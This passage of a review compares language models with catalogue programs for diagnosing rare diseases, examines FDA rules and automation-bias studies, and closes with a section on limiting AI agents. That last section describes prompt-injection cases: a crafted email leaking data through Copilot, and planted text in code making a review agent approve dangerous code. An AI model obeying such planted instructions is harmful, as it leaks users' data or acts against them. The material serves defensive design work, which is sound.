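where *b* is a level that all diseases share for that patient, and *r* here is what sets one disease apart from the others. Subtracting the second-best score from the best removes *b*. The remaining gap is often a good sign of whether the top disease is right, but *b* may be what would have revealed that nothing in the catalogue fits.

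Their patients' diseases were always in the catalogue, so they tested this by deleting entries from collections of scientific abstracts and medical terms. When a program searched for abstracts relevant to a scientific claim, the gap was better than the raw score at predicting whether its top choice was right, but it was the worst of three measures at detecting that no relevant abstract was left. A program could therefore score one disease far above the next when neither is right.

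### Rare diseases

The largest direct comparison seems to favour catalogues. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of system on 5,213 published cases of genetic disease. Exomiser, a widely used catalogue program, ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases and in the top ten in 58.5%. The best of seven language models, OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, ranked it first in 23.6% and in the top ten in 36.8%. Exomiser used only symptoms in this test. It normally uses the patient's genetic data too, which makes it far more accurate. In an earlier study with that data, it ranked the right gene first in 82.6% of cases.

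*Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a serious flaw in such comparisons. Many of the test patients come from published case reports that specialists also use to write the catalogue's disease profiles, so the program may be comparing a patient with a profile based partly on that same patient. The researchers removed every link between a disease and a finding that rested only on the test patient's own paper. The share of cases in which Phenomizer, another catalogue program, ranked the right disease first then fell from 44.8% to 12.2%, and LIRICAL's share fell from 48.7% to 17.2%. In a control test on a smaller set of cases, deleting the same number of comparable links that rested on other papers made almost no difference.

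For 510 of the 2,227 test patients, the correction left the right disease with no profile, and Phenomizer's accuracy on these patients fell from 70.4% to zero. A doctor who sees one of the first patients with a newly discovered disease faces much the same problem, because the catalogue may list the disease but have no profile for the program to match.

After the correction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked the right disease first in 16.6% of cases, slightly more than Phenomizer. The researchers did not repeat the test on Exomiser, but Reese's cases come from the same collection, so Exomiser's lead over the language models was probably inflated too. The correction does not address the unfair advantage that language models may have if their training text included the case reports.

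The better approach also depends on how rare the disease is. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang and colleagues divided patients from this collection into those with ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in 100,000, and those with less rare ones. The language models wrote their diagnoses as free text. The table gives the share of patients for whom the right disease ranked first.

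| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| Eight small language models | 7.2% to 40.6% | 0.7% to 4.6% |
| The researchers' own catalogue program | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Exomiser, from symptoms alone | 21.2% | 13.3% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much better than the catalogue programs on less rare diseases, but its advantage over the researchers' program disappeared on ultra-rare ones. The small models, which a hospital could run on its own computers, almost never found the ultra-rare diseases. The catalogue's position on these diseases is still uncertain, because the 25.6%, which already includes a correction for shared papers, fell to 5.2% under a stricter one. Exomiser ranks genes, not diseases, so its figures are not strictly comparable.

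Other recent results range from very good to poor. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT-5.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave the right first diagnosis in 36 of 40 cases, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 27. Each case represented a different disease from China's official catalogue, which includes only diseases with clear diagnostic criteria. The cases followed a standard template that kept the main symptoms. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, tested GPT-5.4 without outside sources and found that it ranked the right disease first in only 26.5% of 1,243 cases.

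Nguyen's study comes closest to testing how well a language model can diagnose a disease missing from a catalogue. In some of its cases, the researchers could not link the disease to Orphanet, a major rare-disease database, so they used these cases as a stand-in for new or poorly indexed diseases. GPT-5.4 on its own ranked the right disease first in 10.7% of them and in the top five in 18.7%. A program restricted to a catalogue without these diseases would have found none. But 18.7% is low, perhaps because diseases that are hard to find in databases also appear less often in training text.

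GPT-5.4 did far better with biomedical look-up tools and written instructions on diagnostic reasoning, which clinicians had helped to refine. It ranked the right disease first in 60.7% of the same cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 58.0% with the same instructions. Some of this gain may come from sources that drew on the papers describing the test patients, as with Phenomizer. On 515 patients of the US Undiagnosed Diseases Network, whose illnesses remained unexplained after the usual investigations, similar tools and instructions improved GPT-5.3's result only from 16.7% to 20.4%.

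Free generation can therefore find diseases that a fixed-catalogue system ranks too low and diseases missing from its catalogue, though it often does neither very well. In Feldman's test, each language model listed four of the nine diseases that DXplain had ranked too low. The rate was lower for rare diseases. After the correction for shared papers, Phenomizer placed the right disease in its top 100 in 46.6% of cases. Adding up to ten free-text diagnoses from a small language model raised this to 55.1% on average, so the language models found about one in six of the diseases that Phenomizer had missed. Phenomizer had ranked some of the diseases it missed too low and had no profile for others after the correction, so the figure doesn't show which kind the language models found more often. In general medicine, where most diseases are in the catalogue, most of the benefit of free generation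 probably comes from finding diseases that were ranked too low.

### What else free generation produces

A program with a fixed catalogue can suggest the wrong disease, but it can't invent one. Jiang and colleagues asked two clinicians to review 190 names from language models that software had failed to match with any known disease. The clinicians judged about half to be invalid or invented and just under a quarter to be real diseases that the software should have recognised. The models were small, and because the review covered only unmatched names, it doesn't show how often they invent diseases overall. Reese and colleagues matched 94% of all the diagnoses in their study to a disease, though their software accepted near matches and may have let some invented names through. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and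 other older models on 47 real hospital admissions, and the evaluators attributed none of the completely wrong diagnoses to invented information.

A wrong diagnosis is harder to spot when it names a real disease than when it names an invented one. Jiang and Peng's team built a program that combined Phenomizer's ranking with a language model's. Its first choice was right 52.7% of the time when Phenomizer had ranked that disease second to tenth, but only 10.3% of the time when the disease was outside Phenomizer's top 100. Suggestions from outside the top 100, which only free generation could supply, were also harder to verify because the doctor had no stored list of matching findings to check.

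Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Rao and colleagues ran every case three times and found that each model's average score hardly changed, but a model could miss different patients' diagnoses each time and still get the same average. The wording of the request may matter more. Feldman and colleagues asked GPT-4 for at least 25 diagnoses, and it placed the right one in its top five in 36% of cases. Rutledge, whom they cite, gave GPT-4 the same 36 cases and found the right diagnosis in its top six 61% of the time. One extra place on the list is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

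A model can also abandon a correct diagnosis as a case goes on. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) compared diagnoses in the first and third rounds of the same case. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in the first round in 12 of 20 cases. By the third round, it had abandoned three of those correct diagnoses and corrected seven of its eight early errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned six of its ten correct diagnoses and corrected none of its errors.

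DXplain's results vary too, because they depend on what the doctor enters. When laboratory results were included, it listed 26 of the 36 diagnoses if it received all the findings and 23 if it received only those that doctors considered relevant. In a sample of cases, three doctors all agreed on only 20% of the findings that at least one of them had marked as relevant.

There is little evidence that free generation leads to more needless tests, although long lists of possible diseases might. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), evaluators scored the choice of tests in 149 primary-care cases. Claude Opus received 90.3 points out of 100, GPT 80.5 and physicians 66.9. These scores measure overall quality, not the number of unnecessary tests. *KlinikeBench* found instead that models left out necessary steps. Claude Opus 5 completed all the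 required uses of clinical tools in only 44.1% of cases, less than half as often as it got the diagnosis right.

Catalogue programs can also send patients for the wrong tests. The catalogue program in *One Score, Two Decisions* was wrong about roughly three in ten of the patients for whom it was most confident. Such an error can lead to unnecessary genetic tests for the patient and then for relatives. Most of the wrong answers still pointed to the right gene, so the first test would often have been useful. But some confused a disease that a child can inherit from one parent with one that requires a faulty gene from both parents, and the family would then get the wrong advice about having another child.

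How much a suggestion helps or harms also depends on the doctor. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while physicians who could use it scored 76%, barely more than the 74% scored by those who could not.

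## Does offering several options keep clinicians from over-relying on a machine?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software that gives doctors one specific answer as a medical device, but it leaves much of the software that lists several options unregulated. FDA originally argued that doctors are more likely to accept a wrong answer if it is the only one on the screen. But in an experiment with 101 radiologists, those who saw a list of five diagnoses were the most likely to adopt the machine's mistakes.

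### How FDA came to prefer lists

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria, which in outline are:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and clinical guidelines.
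3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It allows them to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of the four remains a device, which can mean that the developer needs FDA's permission before selling it.

FDA introduced lists when it interpreted the criterion on recommendations; none of the criteria mentions them. It published drafts of its interpretation in 2017 and 2019 and the final version in September 2022. According to *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), FDA's slides explaining the final version, software met the criterion if it produced a list of diagnoses or treatments, prioritized or not, or a list of possible next steps. It failed if it produced a specific diagnosis or course of treatment,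 a treatment plan for a particular patient, or a time-critical alarm.

FDA based the distinction on automation bias. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* quotes FDA as saying that over-reliance may be more likely when software gives "a single, specific, selected output" than when it gives a list. FDA reasoned that a user who sees only one output is more likely to accept it without weighing other information. It saw a similar risk in urgent situations, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to consider anything else.

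The rule concerns the form of the output. A developer can write the list in advance or have a language model compose it. The rule sets no minimum for how often the list must include the right diagnosis, so a list that often omits it can still qualify.

Industry lawyers objected to the rule from the start. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022) argued that Congress could not have meant automation bias to disqualify software, since all clinical decision support involves automation. It also warned that adding unlikely options could do more harm than good when the software finds one outcome far more likely than the rest. A developer could satisfy FDA by listing four implausible diseases below the favoured one, which would add to the doctor's reading without giving any better reason to doubt the first entry.

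According to Covington, another law firm, developers seemed to have to offer several options for every patient, even where good practice left only one. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that FDA had imposed conditions that the Act arguably does not contain. FDA appeared to base its position partly on the Act's use of the plural "recommendations".

### The two revisions of January 2026

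FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued another replacement on 29 January. FDA's March slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), describe the later document simply as a re-issue.

The most important change is an exception for single answers. In the current text, FDA still holds that software fails the criterion on recommendations if it gives a specific output or directive. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other requirements, FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules, a policy it calls enforcement discretion.

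Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* concludes that software that gives a single recommendation can now count as non-device software. Covington's interpretation is closer to the text. FDA has not changed its reading of the Act, so the software is still a device, and FDA has only said that it will not take action against it. FDA could reverse that policy by revising the guidance, which is not legally binding.

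| | September 2022 | 29 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| List of options | Meets the criterion on recommendations | Meets it |
| One specific answer | Fails it | Fails it, but FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Time-critical use | Fails the criterion on recommendations | Fails the criterion on independent review |
| Role of automation bias | A reason to prefer lists to single answers | A reason to make sure that doctors can check the basis of the advice |

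FDA's examples show what the exception covers. A program may propose a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and may show just one disease when the alternatives are "highly improbable", provided that a health professional reviews and finalises the result. A program may also recommend a single antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It may direct a patient with chronic back pain to a surgeon or to conservative treatment, but not a patient with a fresh injury who might need immediate care.

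As Covington notes, the FDA does not explain how a developer should decide that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. The antibiotic example doesn't clarify this, because several drugs will often suit the same infection. The exception also relies on the software's own estimate of the alternatives. If a program wrongly gives the patient's real disease a very low probability, it may show a single wrong answer, and the doctor won't see other options when they are needed.

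FDA now discusses automation bias under the criterion on independent review. It reasons that doctors who must act urgently can't check the basis of a recommendation and will rely on it more. FDA still prefers lists, but in this passage it no longer gives its earlier argument for them, that a single output encourages more automation bias than a list does.

Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that FDA's only citation for its concern about automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics paper. University of Maryland researchers Goodman and Morgan (2026) worry instead, in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, that many generative tools could now reach clinics without FDA's review. They write that too little information might cause some patients to be overlooked, but too much could bury the important details or lead to unnecessary tests. They want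 researchers to test whether AI should offer a long differential diagnosis or only the leading possibilities.

The January guidance barely covers generative AI. On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use it. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want FDA to hold developers responsible for safety, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). FDA plans to draft guidance over the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

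### One diagnosis, five diagnoses or an explanation

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption behind the FDA's rule fairly directly. In the study, 101 American radiologists with an average of almost 14 years' medical experience diagnosed the same 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans. The radiologists typed their diagnoses as free text, so they could always give an answer the machine had not suggested.

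One group worked without advice. The others received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five diagnoses ranked by likelihood with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

| | No advice | One diagnosis | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
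|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Cases in which GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | (no advice) | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice | (baseline) | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed the first diagnosis when it was right | (no advice) | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed the first diagnosis when it was wrong | (no advice) | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

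The ranges arise because the researchers separated cases where GPT-4's explanation was right from cases where it was wrong. With step-by-step reasoning, a wrong diagnosis never came with a right explanation, so there is only one figure for that case.

Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses followed a wrong first diagnosis more than twice as often as the other groups, which suggests that lists don't protect people from automation bias. Their accuracy was just 2.5 points higher than with no advice, with a 95% confidence interval from a four-point loss to a nine-point gain. Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant improvement over no advice.

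Spitzer and colleagues suggest that listing five diagnoses creates an illusion of completeness, as in the fault-tree experiments, where people gave too little weight to causes missing from a diagram. This could explain errors in the four cases where the list omitted the right diagnosis. It explains errors less well in three other cases, where GPT-4 ranked the right diagnosis second, because a radiologist who took the list to be complete still had to choose among its entries.

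The ranking may have made the first entry more persuasive. A doctor who sees the obvious alternatives ranked lower may feel that someone has already weighed and rejected them. A doctor given a single diagnosis has to think of the alternatives and may find that one of them fits better. The experiment did not test this explanation, which would require comparing ranked lists with unranked ones.

Another possible reason is that the step-by-step explanations gave more detail about a single disease, and more detail gives an expert more chances to notice a mistake. The lists averaged 209 words and the explanations 189, so a radiologist with a list had about 40 words on each disease, while one with an explanation had almost five times as many on just one.

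### How far can the radiology result be trusted?

The percentages for wrong advice come from very few cases. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in five cases in the single-diagnosis format, seven in the list format and four with reasoning. Dozens of radiologists judged these cases, but one unusually tempting mistake could still strongly affect the average.

The groups also saw different mistakes, because GPT-4's answers changed with the format the researchers requested. Its wrong first choices in the lists may have been more convincing. After the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a right answer were still about 2.8 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with a list. But this adjustment cannot account for how plausible a wrong diagnosis looked.

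The researchers also analyzed only the cases in which GPT-4's advice was equally good or equally bad in all three formats. Accuracy was 96% with a list, 94% with reasoning, 90% with a single diagnosis and 78% with no advice, and the formats did not differ significantly. The published percentages fit a subset of eight cases. Accuracy was so high that GPT-4 was probably right in all of them. The check therefore suggests that a list does no harm when its first entry is right, but it does not test what happens when the advice is wrong.

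In a third analysis, which adjusted for the time radiologists took and the length of the texts and answers, the list group was 4.8 points below the group without advice, a significant difference. I am wary of this result because the format of the advice affects both time and length, so adjusting for them may remove part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure.

 

The single-diagnosis group followed wrong advice less often but was not much more accurate. Radiologists in the list group adopted GPT-4's wrong first diagnosis in roughly four to six of the 20 cases, compared with between one and two in the single-diagnosis group. That gap is at least 15 percentage points, yet the two groups' accuracy differed by only 2.5 points. Many radiologists who rejected a wrong single answer must therefore have replaced it with another wrong answer, which may be no better for the patient.

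The researchers used a February 2024 version of GPT-4, which is now an old model. A newer one would probably rank the right diagnosis first more often, so doctors would have fewer mistakes to follow. Spitzer and colleagues think lists may work better with more accurate models. But doctors who rarely see a model fail may also check it less, and we can't tell from this experiment which effect would be larger.

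The result is also only indirect evidence about FDA's rule. FDA regulates software that analyses scans as a device whether it gives one diagnosis or five, so offering a list would not exempt a product like the one in this experiment. Doctors may respond differently to software that works from symptoms and test results.

### Would doctors have made the same mistakes anyway?

Some diseases resemble each other so closely that doctors and software tend to confuse them in the same way, so a doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as a machine has not necessarily copied it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to estimate how often doctors and software make the same mistake independently.

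Thirteen family doctors from Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, drawn from 40 difficult cases. In 140 of the consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened to the conversation and displayed a list of possible diagnoses, which it updated throughout. It also gave brief reasons and suggested questions and examinations. In the other 120, the assistant still produced suggestions, but the doctor never saw them. After each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

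Where the assistant's suggestions were hidden, its leading suggestion was wrong in 47 consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 19 of these (40%). Where the suggestions were visible, the leading one was wrong in 51 consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 (57%). After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the figures were 38.8% and 55.8%.

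On these estimates, seeing the wrong suggestion misled doctors in about 17 of every 100 such consultations, while in about 39 they would have made the same mistake without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to 36.8 percentage points, so the trial neither establishes that the display misled anyone nor rules out a large effect.

Spitzer's radiologists may likewise have made some of GPT-4's mistakes on their own, in which case the 63–80% figure overstates how often the list misled them. Shared mistakes could explain the difference between the formats only if the wrong diagnoses at the top of the lists were also the ones radiologists were most inclined to make themselves.

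The live list helped doctors include the right diagnosis. After adjustment, their three final diagnoses included it in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without. They put it first in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without, but this difference could have been due to chance. Both results include the cases in which the assistant was wrong, so the estimated effect was favourable overall.

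The benefit seemed to depend heavily on the difficulty of the case. The assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases but lowered it by almost eight in the easiest quarter. The researchers defined difficulty by how often the unaided doctors failed, which tends to exaggerate this pattern. Still, a doctor who already has the right answer can gain nothing from more options and may switch to a wrong one.

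There are other reasons to be cautious about the trial's results. The doctors could not look anything up, with or without the assistant, which probably made it appear more useful than it would be in a clinic. At least one researcher is affiliated with the assistant's maker. Every doctor who had the assistant saw the same kind of display, so the trial can't show whether a single suggestion would have misled them more or less than the list.

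### When doctors already know the alternatives

A list may help by reminding doctors of possibilities that a single answer would lead them to overlook. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, casts some doubt on that idea. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. For each image, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

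| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

BI-RADS is a short fixed option set that radiologists use routinely. They knew the other categories without seeing a list and could easily have chosen one. Even so, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by nearly half in the most experienced group and by more than half in the others.

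The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because three in ten suggestions in the main test were wrong, far more than from a system in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The right suggestions may also have raised the higher percentages, so the fall is not a pure measure of harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did compare wrong advice with none, and reports that wrong advice made them significantly less accurate.

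In ordinary practice, the rate appears to be lower but still worrying. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the mistake led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

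Doctors also defer to other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. The medical students who missed a heart attack after hearing that a family doctor suspected a blood clot made a similar mistake. Some of what people call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to trust advice.

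A machine can also mislead clinicians by leaving something out. In another study in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers the readers detected fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The sample was small and contained an unusually large number of AI errors. But it shows a risk that adding options can't remove, since a reader may take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

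### Does training protect doctors?

If doctors over-rely on software because they don't understand its limits, teaching them about those limits should help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult advice from a language model if they chose. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, identifies the model as ChatGPT-4o. The comparison group was offered unmodified advice, while the advice offered to the other group contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases.

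The physicians who received the errors scored 14 percentage points lower than the comparison group, which scored 84.9%, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. For the diagnosis that the physicians ranked first, the gap was 18.3 points. If the 14 points are an average over all six cases and the whole loss occurred in the three with errors, accuracy in those three was about 28 points lower.

The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable. It doesn't show that training is useless, because every participant had taken the course and untrained physicians might have done even worse. No group worked without AI, so the 14 points are the difference between getting good and bad advice. Part of that difference may come from the model helping the comparison group.

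### What a list changes

Lists affect which diagnoses clinicians consider. In the Berlin checklist experiment, students wrote down the right diagnosis more often when the list contained it, and the Madrid doctors included it more often among their final three. Neither result guarantees that clinicians will weigh the entries against each other instead of accepting the top one.

Trusting only the first few entries matters most when the list is long. In the comparison with DXplain, GPT-4 placed the right diagnosis between sixth and twenty-fifth in 28% of cases, and a doctor who looked only at the first few entries would have missed it. In Spitzer's experiment, there was less to gain from considering the other entries. Even a radiologist who always picked the best entry could have corrected only three of GPT-4's seven wrong first choices, because the right diagnosis for the other four was not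 on the list.

One remedy, which Sánchez recommends, is for doctors to form their own opinion before they look at the machine's, so that at least one diagnosis does not come from the software. But Spitzer and colleagues cite a trial in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis and made little difference afterwards. Committing to a diagnosis early may therefore protect doctors from wrong suggestions but also keep them from benefiting from correct ones.

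Cusacovich and colleagues propose changes to the display, such as clearer signs of uncertainty and a prompt to consider alternatives before accepting a suggestion. They would also separate generating hypotheses from endorsing one. An unranked list would be the simplest way to do this, but it would withhold useful information whenever the ranking is good.

The FDA's other safeguard, that doctors should be able to check the basis of the advice, has somewhat better but still mixed support. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that automation bias grows as advice becomes harder to verify, and radiologists did best when GPT-4 set out its reasoning. But they followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with hardly any explanation. Step-by-step reasoning did better than a bare answer at least partly because GPT-4 was right in one more case and radiologists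 followed it more readily when it was right. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping doctors tell good advice from bad.

A regulator can easily see whether software offers a list, but can see over-reliance only when doctors use the software and it makes mistakes. Sánchez argues that evaluations should measure how doctors perform with and without a system, and how often they disagree with it. For a program that lists diagnoses, such a test would need to include cases where the right answer is second on the list and cases where it is missing, because a doctor who handles one kind well may still fail at the other.

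## How do designers limit what an AI agent can do, and what does each limit cost?

An AI agent's choices often take effect immediately, whereas a doctor can reject a wrong diagnosis that software suggests. Designers therefore restrict which choices an agent can make, to guard against both model mistakes and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case called EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose confidential data even if the user clicked on nothing.

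Training and filters make prompt injection attacks harder but don't rule them out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and recommends restricting what a misled model can do. A closed set of actions limits the damage because planted text can only lead the model to choose actions that the designer wrote.

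### The action-selector pattern

The action selector is the most restrictive design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The model reads a request and translates it into one or more calls that the developer has written in advance. Ordinary software then runs the calls, and the results never go back to the model. Their example is a customer-service chatbot with three actions: fetching a link to the customer's last order, directing the customer to the page for changing a password, and directing the customer to the page for changing payment details.

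The action-selector pattern gives the model a fixed set of options and doesn't let it see the results of its actions. If an attacker plants an instruction in an order record, an ordinary agent would read the record and might obey, but an action selector never sees it. Planted text can still reach the model through the request itself, for instance if a customer copies it from a malicious website. Even then, because the options are fixed, the worst outcome is that the chatbot takes one of its other two actions, such as sending a link to the password page to a customer who asked about a sofa.

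With this pattern, the model can still pick the wrong action, and the actions the developer wrote may themselves be unsafe. If the developer lets the model fill in details such as an order number, the chatbot could also fetch another customer's order unless the software separately checks who is asking.

An action selector works only for requests the developer foresaw. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant asked to gather every PDF about tax into a single folder. An action selector could do this only if someone had written a command for it, and the model could not read the files to judge which ones concern tax. The researchers conclude that the assistant would lose most of the benefit of using a language model. Because the model does not see the results of its actions, it also cannot do any task in which the second step depends on the result of the first.

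### Typed tools with free arguments

Most agents see the results of their actions and fill in the arguments of each call themselves. A typed tool declares what kind of value each argument takes, such as a number, a date or free text, and the software rejects a call that doesn't fit. This restricts the form of an argument but does little to restrict its content. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews computer code. Its configuration file allows two functions from the code-hosting service GitHub, one that fetches a proposed change and one that posts a comment on it. An instruction hidden in the code could not make the agent delete the project through these functions, but it could make the agent post a comment approving dangerous code, because the comment only has to be text.

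Designers can regain some of the action selector's protection with the plan-then-execute pattern, in which the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email a fixed address. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. The agent again loses flexibility, since it can't choose a new tool based on what it finds.

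Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, measured what agents lose when their catalogue of tools is incomplete. They gave agents 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, such as editing a slide deck or renaming the tracks of a recording. Some agents could act only through a catalogue of ready-made commands for each application, while others used the screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would.

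The catalogue could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the graders checked. The best agent with the catalogue completed 48.2% of the tasks, which is possible because some tasks had fewer conditions than others. The best screen-using agent completed 59.1%, although it ran on an older model. When the researchers added the missing commands, success with the catalogue rose to 69.3%. That figure is an upper bound, because they used the graders' conditions to identify the missing commands, and a designer doesn't have those conditions before release.

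The average also hides large differences between programs. The best agent that used the catalogue completed every task in a program for making games but only 9.8% of those in a program for debugging graphics. The researchers examined 80 of its failures and attributed 93.8% to commands that were missing or did not work as documented, rather than to poor choices among the commands.

Adding tools doesn't help unless the agent uses them. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) reports a test in which screen-using agents had extra tools, but even strong models called them in only 36.3% of tasks. Another project reported that adding tools without further training can make such an agent perform worse.

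### A list of safe actions is not a list of safe plans

A reviewer can approve 12 tools in an afternoon, but an agent can combine them into 12⁵ = 248,832 five-step sequences, even without counting the different arguments each tool can take. At one minute per sequence, reviewing them all would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two working years. The reviewer could feasibly check all 144 ordered pairs of tools instead, but would miss any harm that requires three steps.

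*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four calls that look harmless leak confidential data. A manager asks an agent to summarise how the company's pay compares with the rest of the industry. The agent is allowed to read company files, fetch web pages, summarise text and send email, and it does each of these once. The email it sends contains salaries that the company meant for internal use only. No attacker is involved, and a rule against emailing a file straight after reading it would not catch the leak, because the agent fetches a web page and writes a summary in between.

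ChainCaps is also the name of the researchers' remedy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It attaches to each piece of data a set of permitted destinations. When a tool combines several inputs, the output may go only where all of the inputs may go:

*B*(output) = *B*(tool) ∩ *B*(input 1) ∩ *B*(input 2) ∩ …

Here *B* is the set of permitted destinations, and *B*(tool) is a limit the designer can set on anything the tool produces. In the salary example, with no extra limit on the tools, the sets would be as follows.

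| Step | Is the call harmless alone? | Where the result may go |
|---|---|---|
| Read the salary file | Yes | Screen |
| Fetch industry pay figures | Yes | Screen, email |
| Summarise both | Yes | Screen |
| Email the summary | Yes | ChainCaps blocks the call |

The manager can still read the summary on screen. As data passes through more tools, the set of places it may be sent can shrink but never grow, so the program doesn't need to check all 248,832 sequences in advance.

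In a test with five models, attacks that tried to move restricted data succeeded 25% to 68% of the time without ChainCaps and at most 4.8% of the time with it. The agents still completed at least 96% of the legitimate tasks. But these results depend on correct descriptions of where each kind of data may go. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts had written the descriptions, but only 27.3% when the descriptions were naive. It also wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult legitimate tasks, or 20% if it cleared its records between tasks. It can't track data that moves inside a script.

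Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, uses a small example to prove that abilities that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose a forbidden result requires two abilities. An agent with only one of them can't reach the result and so passes a safety check, but combining the abilities makes the result reachable. Reading private files and sending messages are one such pair. Spera also examined 900 recorded runs in which agents used several tools, and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more earlier results at once. Those runs weren't necessarily dangerous, but the structure behind the problem is common.

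Spera also shows that a program can quickly calculate everything that a given set of abilities makes possible. But the program needs a complete table of which abilities jointly enable which results. Someone has to write that table, and it will lack any harmful combination that nobody thought of.

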